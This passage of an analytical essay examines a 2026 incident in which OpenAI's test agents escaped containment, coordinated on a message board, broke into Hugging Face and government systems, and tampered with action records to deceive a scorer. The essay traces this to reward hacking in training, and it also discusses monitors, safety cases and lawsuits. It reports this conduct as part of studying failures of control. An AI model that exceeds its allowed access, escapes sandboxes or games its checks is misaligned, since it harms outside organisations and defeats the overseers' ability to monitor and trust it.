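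| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared service, which went down | Staff found that agents had administrator control of it, took it offline and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | Resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | Investigated an alarm and discovered the connection with Hugging Face |

By 5 July OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of part of the environment that was supposed to contain them. It blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests two days later. Agents got out through a different weakness the next day. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI detected nothing suspicious until 19 July.

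OpenAI now has AI models read other models' reasoning and report signs of danger. The company says this system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI judged the system on an incident it already understood, and such an incident is easier to catch than a new one. An alarm also helps only if staff act on it, and in June the staff who investigated one let the test continue.

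*Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later called the attack "entirely foreseeable". After 5 July it was certainly foreseeable that agents would try to get out again, but their cooperation was much harder to predict. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached goals that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. Of 533 agents that were using the message board before the attack, over 90% soon joined in. OpenAI's staff had seen the messages, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how important the messages were.

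### Faults in the test and choices by the agents

Some of the causes lay in the test. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up than a solved one:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

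OpenAI also gave the agents much more time to reason than its customers get, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the message board. The agents shared a service that did not keep them apart. OpenAI had left out the filters, standing instructions and automatic reviews it uses in its products.

None of this required an agent to break into another company. Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. Großmann quotes one that reasoned: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong version of METR's report, pointed out that another agent declined to take part and called the plan malicious. The agents' reasoning contradicts a July report in Fortune (2026) that the models might not have considered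 their behaviour cheating. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' sample showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% succeeded in places. They were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, and OpenAI found little sign that they were trying to deceive people.

Großmann warns against calling any bad outcome "unintended" afterwards, because misalignment then explains every failure. The warning applies less here because OpenAI had decided before the test that the agents should stay isolated.

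OpenAI's researchers reviewed the research model's training and found that cheating had increased because it earned rewards, a problem known as *reward hacking*. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the computer, changed the time and received a reward. An agent trained this way is more likely to look for a way around a restriction when it cannot do a task. OpenAI therefore shares responsibility for the agents' choices as well as for the test.

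OpenAI later tried to measure how much the missing safeguards mattered. When it gave models the instructions and software it uses in its products, attempts to break into outside infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold. This is strong evidence that the set-up mattered, although the experiments were preliminary and OpenAI ran them itself. If 700 agents would otherwise have made such attempts, a hundredfold drop would still leave seven, and in July one agent's discovery could soon reach hundreds of others.

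### Accidents at other organisations

Developers other than OpenAI have also lost control of tests. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have found that their AI systems broke into places they should not have. Anthropic's models accessed the systems of three real organisations during testing, according to a headline in Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had misconfigured the tests and that the cases went back to April. Google has also disclosed a case.

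Britain's AI Security Institute also reported unsanctioned actions in its own runs, so a public body can have the same problem as a company racing to release a product. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has said that incidents involving the institute and the security company Irregular were separate from the one at Hugging Face.

The cases vary greatly in seriousness. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. Both are failures of control, but neither caused nearly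 as much damage as the Hugging Face incident, so the number of incidents is a poor measure of harm.

### A forecast come true or an ordinary security failure

Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on her blog Planned Obsolescence, called the July attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. People who share her view think that a forecast risk had become a present harm and that the years spent forecasting it were justified.

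Good evidence supports part of this. OpenAI describes the attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. As in Bostrom's paperclip example, a harmless goal (here, a passing score) led the agents to seek access that nobody had given them.

The attack fell short of the full loss of control that Bengio and colleagues had judged in February to be beyond current systems. OpenAI could shut the agents down once it knew about them, and Hugging Face could cut off their access. But the outcome also depended on luck, because many agents, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, stopped around the start of 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. The episode therefore supports forecasts of temporary loss of control much better than forecasts of extinction.

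Breakthrough Journal, whose writers have spent much of their careers criticising predictions of environmental catastrophe, sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. It points out that the agents had learned to cheat in training, and that OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, huge computing budgets and a poorly secured environment. It also argues that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released models with reasonable safeguards, and that talk of runaway machines has diverted attention from how people might misuse AI. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security consultancy IANS, similarly emphasises the gaps in monitoring and the missed warnings.

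The ignored alarm in June and the hundredfold reduction both support the sceptics. OpenAI also has a reason to prefer the dramatic account, because a new kind of threat sounds less embarrassing than a test that should have stopped on 5 July. But ordinary security work would not have been enough. The agents found weaknesses that the software's own makers did not know about, and they kept looking until they succeeded. When OpenAI tested its agents against the improved defences that autumn, they got out again. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet.

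Whether the agents had anything like volition matters little to Hugging Face, but it matters more for prevention, since a company that blames only its network will leave the training unchanged. The two concerns also compete less than Breakthrough Journal suggests. OpenAI expects human attackers to use groups of agents deliberately, so better defences should help against both.

### A safety case for dangerous tests

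Breakthrough Journal compares these tests to test flights, which push an aircraft to its limits to find out how it fails. But engineers keep test flights away from crowded places and must show beforehand that they have done so. In several industries, such as nuclear power, an operator must present a *safety case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough under stated conditions. Tests of dangerous AI abilities could require a safety case too.

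Because developers remove safeguards for capability tests, a test may be more dangerous than the product. Running more agents increases the danger. If each agent independently had a one-in-10,000 chance of escaping (an invented figure), the chance of at least one escape would be about 1% for 100 agents and 95% for 30,000. Agents that share discoveries are not independent, so one escape may lead to hundreds. A developer that launches tens of thousands of agents therefore needs much better evidence of safety than one that launches a hundred.

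A group of state attorneys general led by Iowa made nearly the same demand. According to the Iowa Attorney General (2026), the group asked OpenAI to stop all the tests that led to the hack until it could show it was able to run them in a controlled and responsible way.

The events of 5–7 July are the strongest evidence for the idea. OpenAI's staff knew then that agents had defeated one barrier, and a safety case would have required them to explain why the remaining barriers would hold. Much of the company's Preparedness Framework would not have prompted them to ask this, because it ties safeguards at the "High" level to a model's release, and the agents escaped during internal research.

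A safety case could still be wrong, so it would have to rely on measures that work against unknown weaknesses, such as no internet access and a reliable way to stop every agent at once. It would also slow testing. If the requirements were too heavy, developers might test less and release models whose dangers they had not measured. Even so, this proposal has the best support of the three, because it does not depend on whether the agents were an early sign of catastrophe or a badly managed computer program.

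### What the response cost

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July, and five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September, also describes a two-week pause in some training of models the company planned to release. Another pause followed in September. Anthropic halted cyber evaluations and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

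That is more than the roughly 100 technical staff that Britain's AI Security Institute reports. Three months of their work would be 37.5 person-years. They came from product teams, so Anthropic probably gave up more work on new features than on present harms. Reliability and privacy also matter to people who use Claude today. It is unclear whether any company moved staff away from work on subjects such as distressed users or intimate images.

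A less obvious drawback of halting an evaluation is that the developer learns less about what its models can do. The drawback is small if the model stays switched off, as OpenAI's research model did, but larger if work on similar models continues.

Investigating the accident also took up scarce experts' time. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in free computing credits from the company. They had so many records that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope, and the investigators could not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether the planned remedies would work. METR wants future investigations to answer both questions, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

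### Lawsuits, new rules and the return to training

The state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 4 August in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), demanding records of any concerns or complaints about safeguards in testing. Alabama then issued a subpoena, which its Attorney General announced on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

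California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 cases. IBTimes UK points out that these incidents were not necessarily successful attacks. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that agents allegedly entered foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, which would be more serious than anything that happened at Hugging Face. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, adds that Bonta accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigation. No court has yet tested the claims. OpenAI told NPR that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory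 has identified.

California wants an order changing OpenAI's practices and up to $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

or about the value of the credits that Wijk and colleagues used. The court could count many violations in each incident, but the order would probably matter more to OpenAI than the money. Civil penalties would not compensate Hugging Face.

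Internal rules that OpenAI wrote in August require staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. On 20 September, an agent exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the training run continued for another two hours, which would mean the rule failed in its first known serious test.

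OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. It announced the pause on 25 September and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes offline environments for training and testing, and the attacks its own agents made on them. The company fixed the flaws the agents found. It said that agents had no easy route left to the internet that they could use while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out harder routes, or routes that the monitors would detect.

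Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, disclosed on 22 October that they had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not checked the repairs. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

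Major AI companies have signed an agreement with the White House on responsible development, but NPR says it is not binding. Outside checks still depend largely on the developers' consent. In November OpenAI began a trial in which METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire can examine experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons. A reader of METR's August report had asked for access and editorial independence like that of American air-accident investigators, guaranteed by law if necessary.
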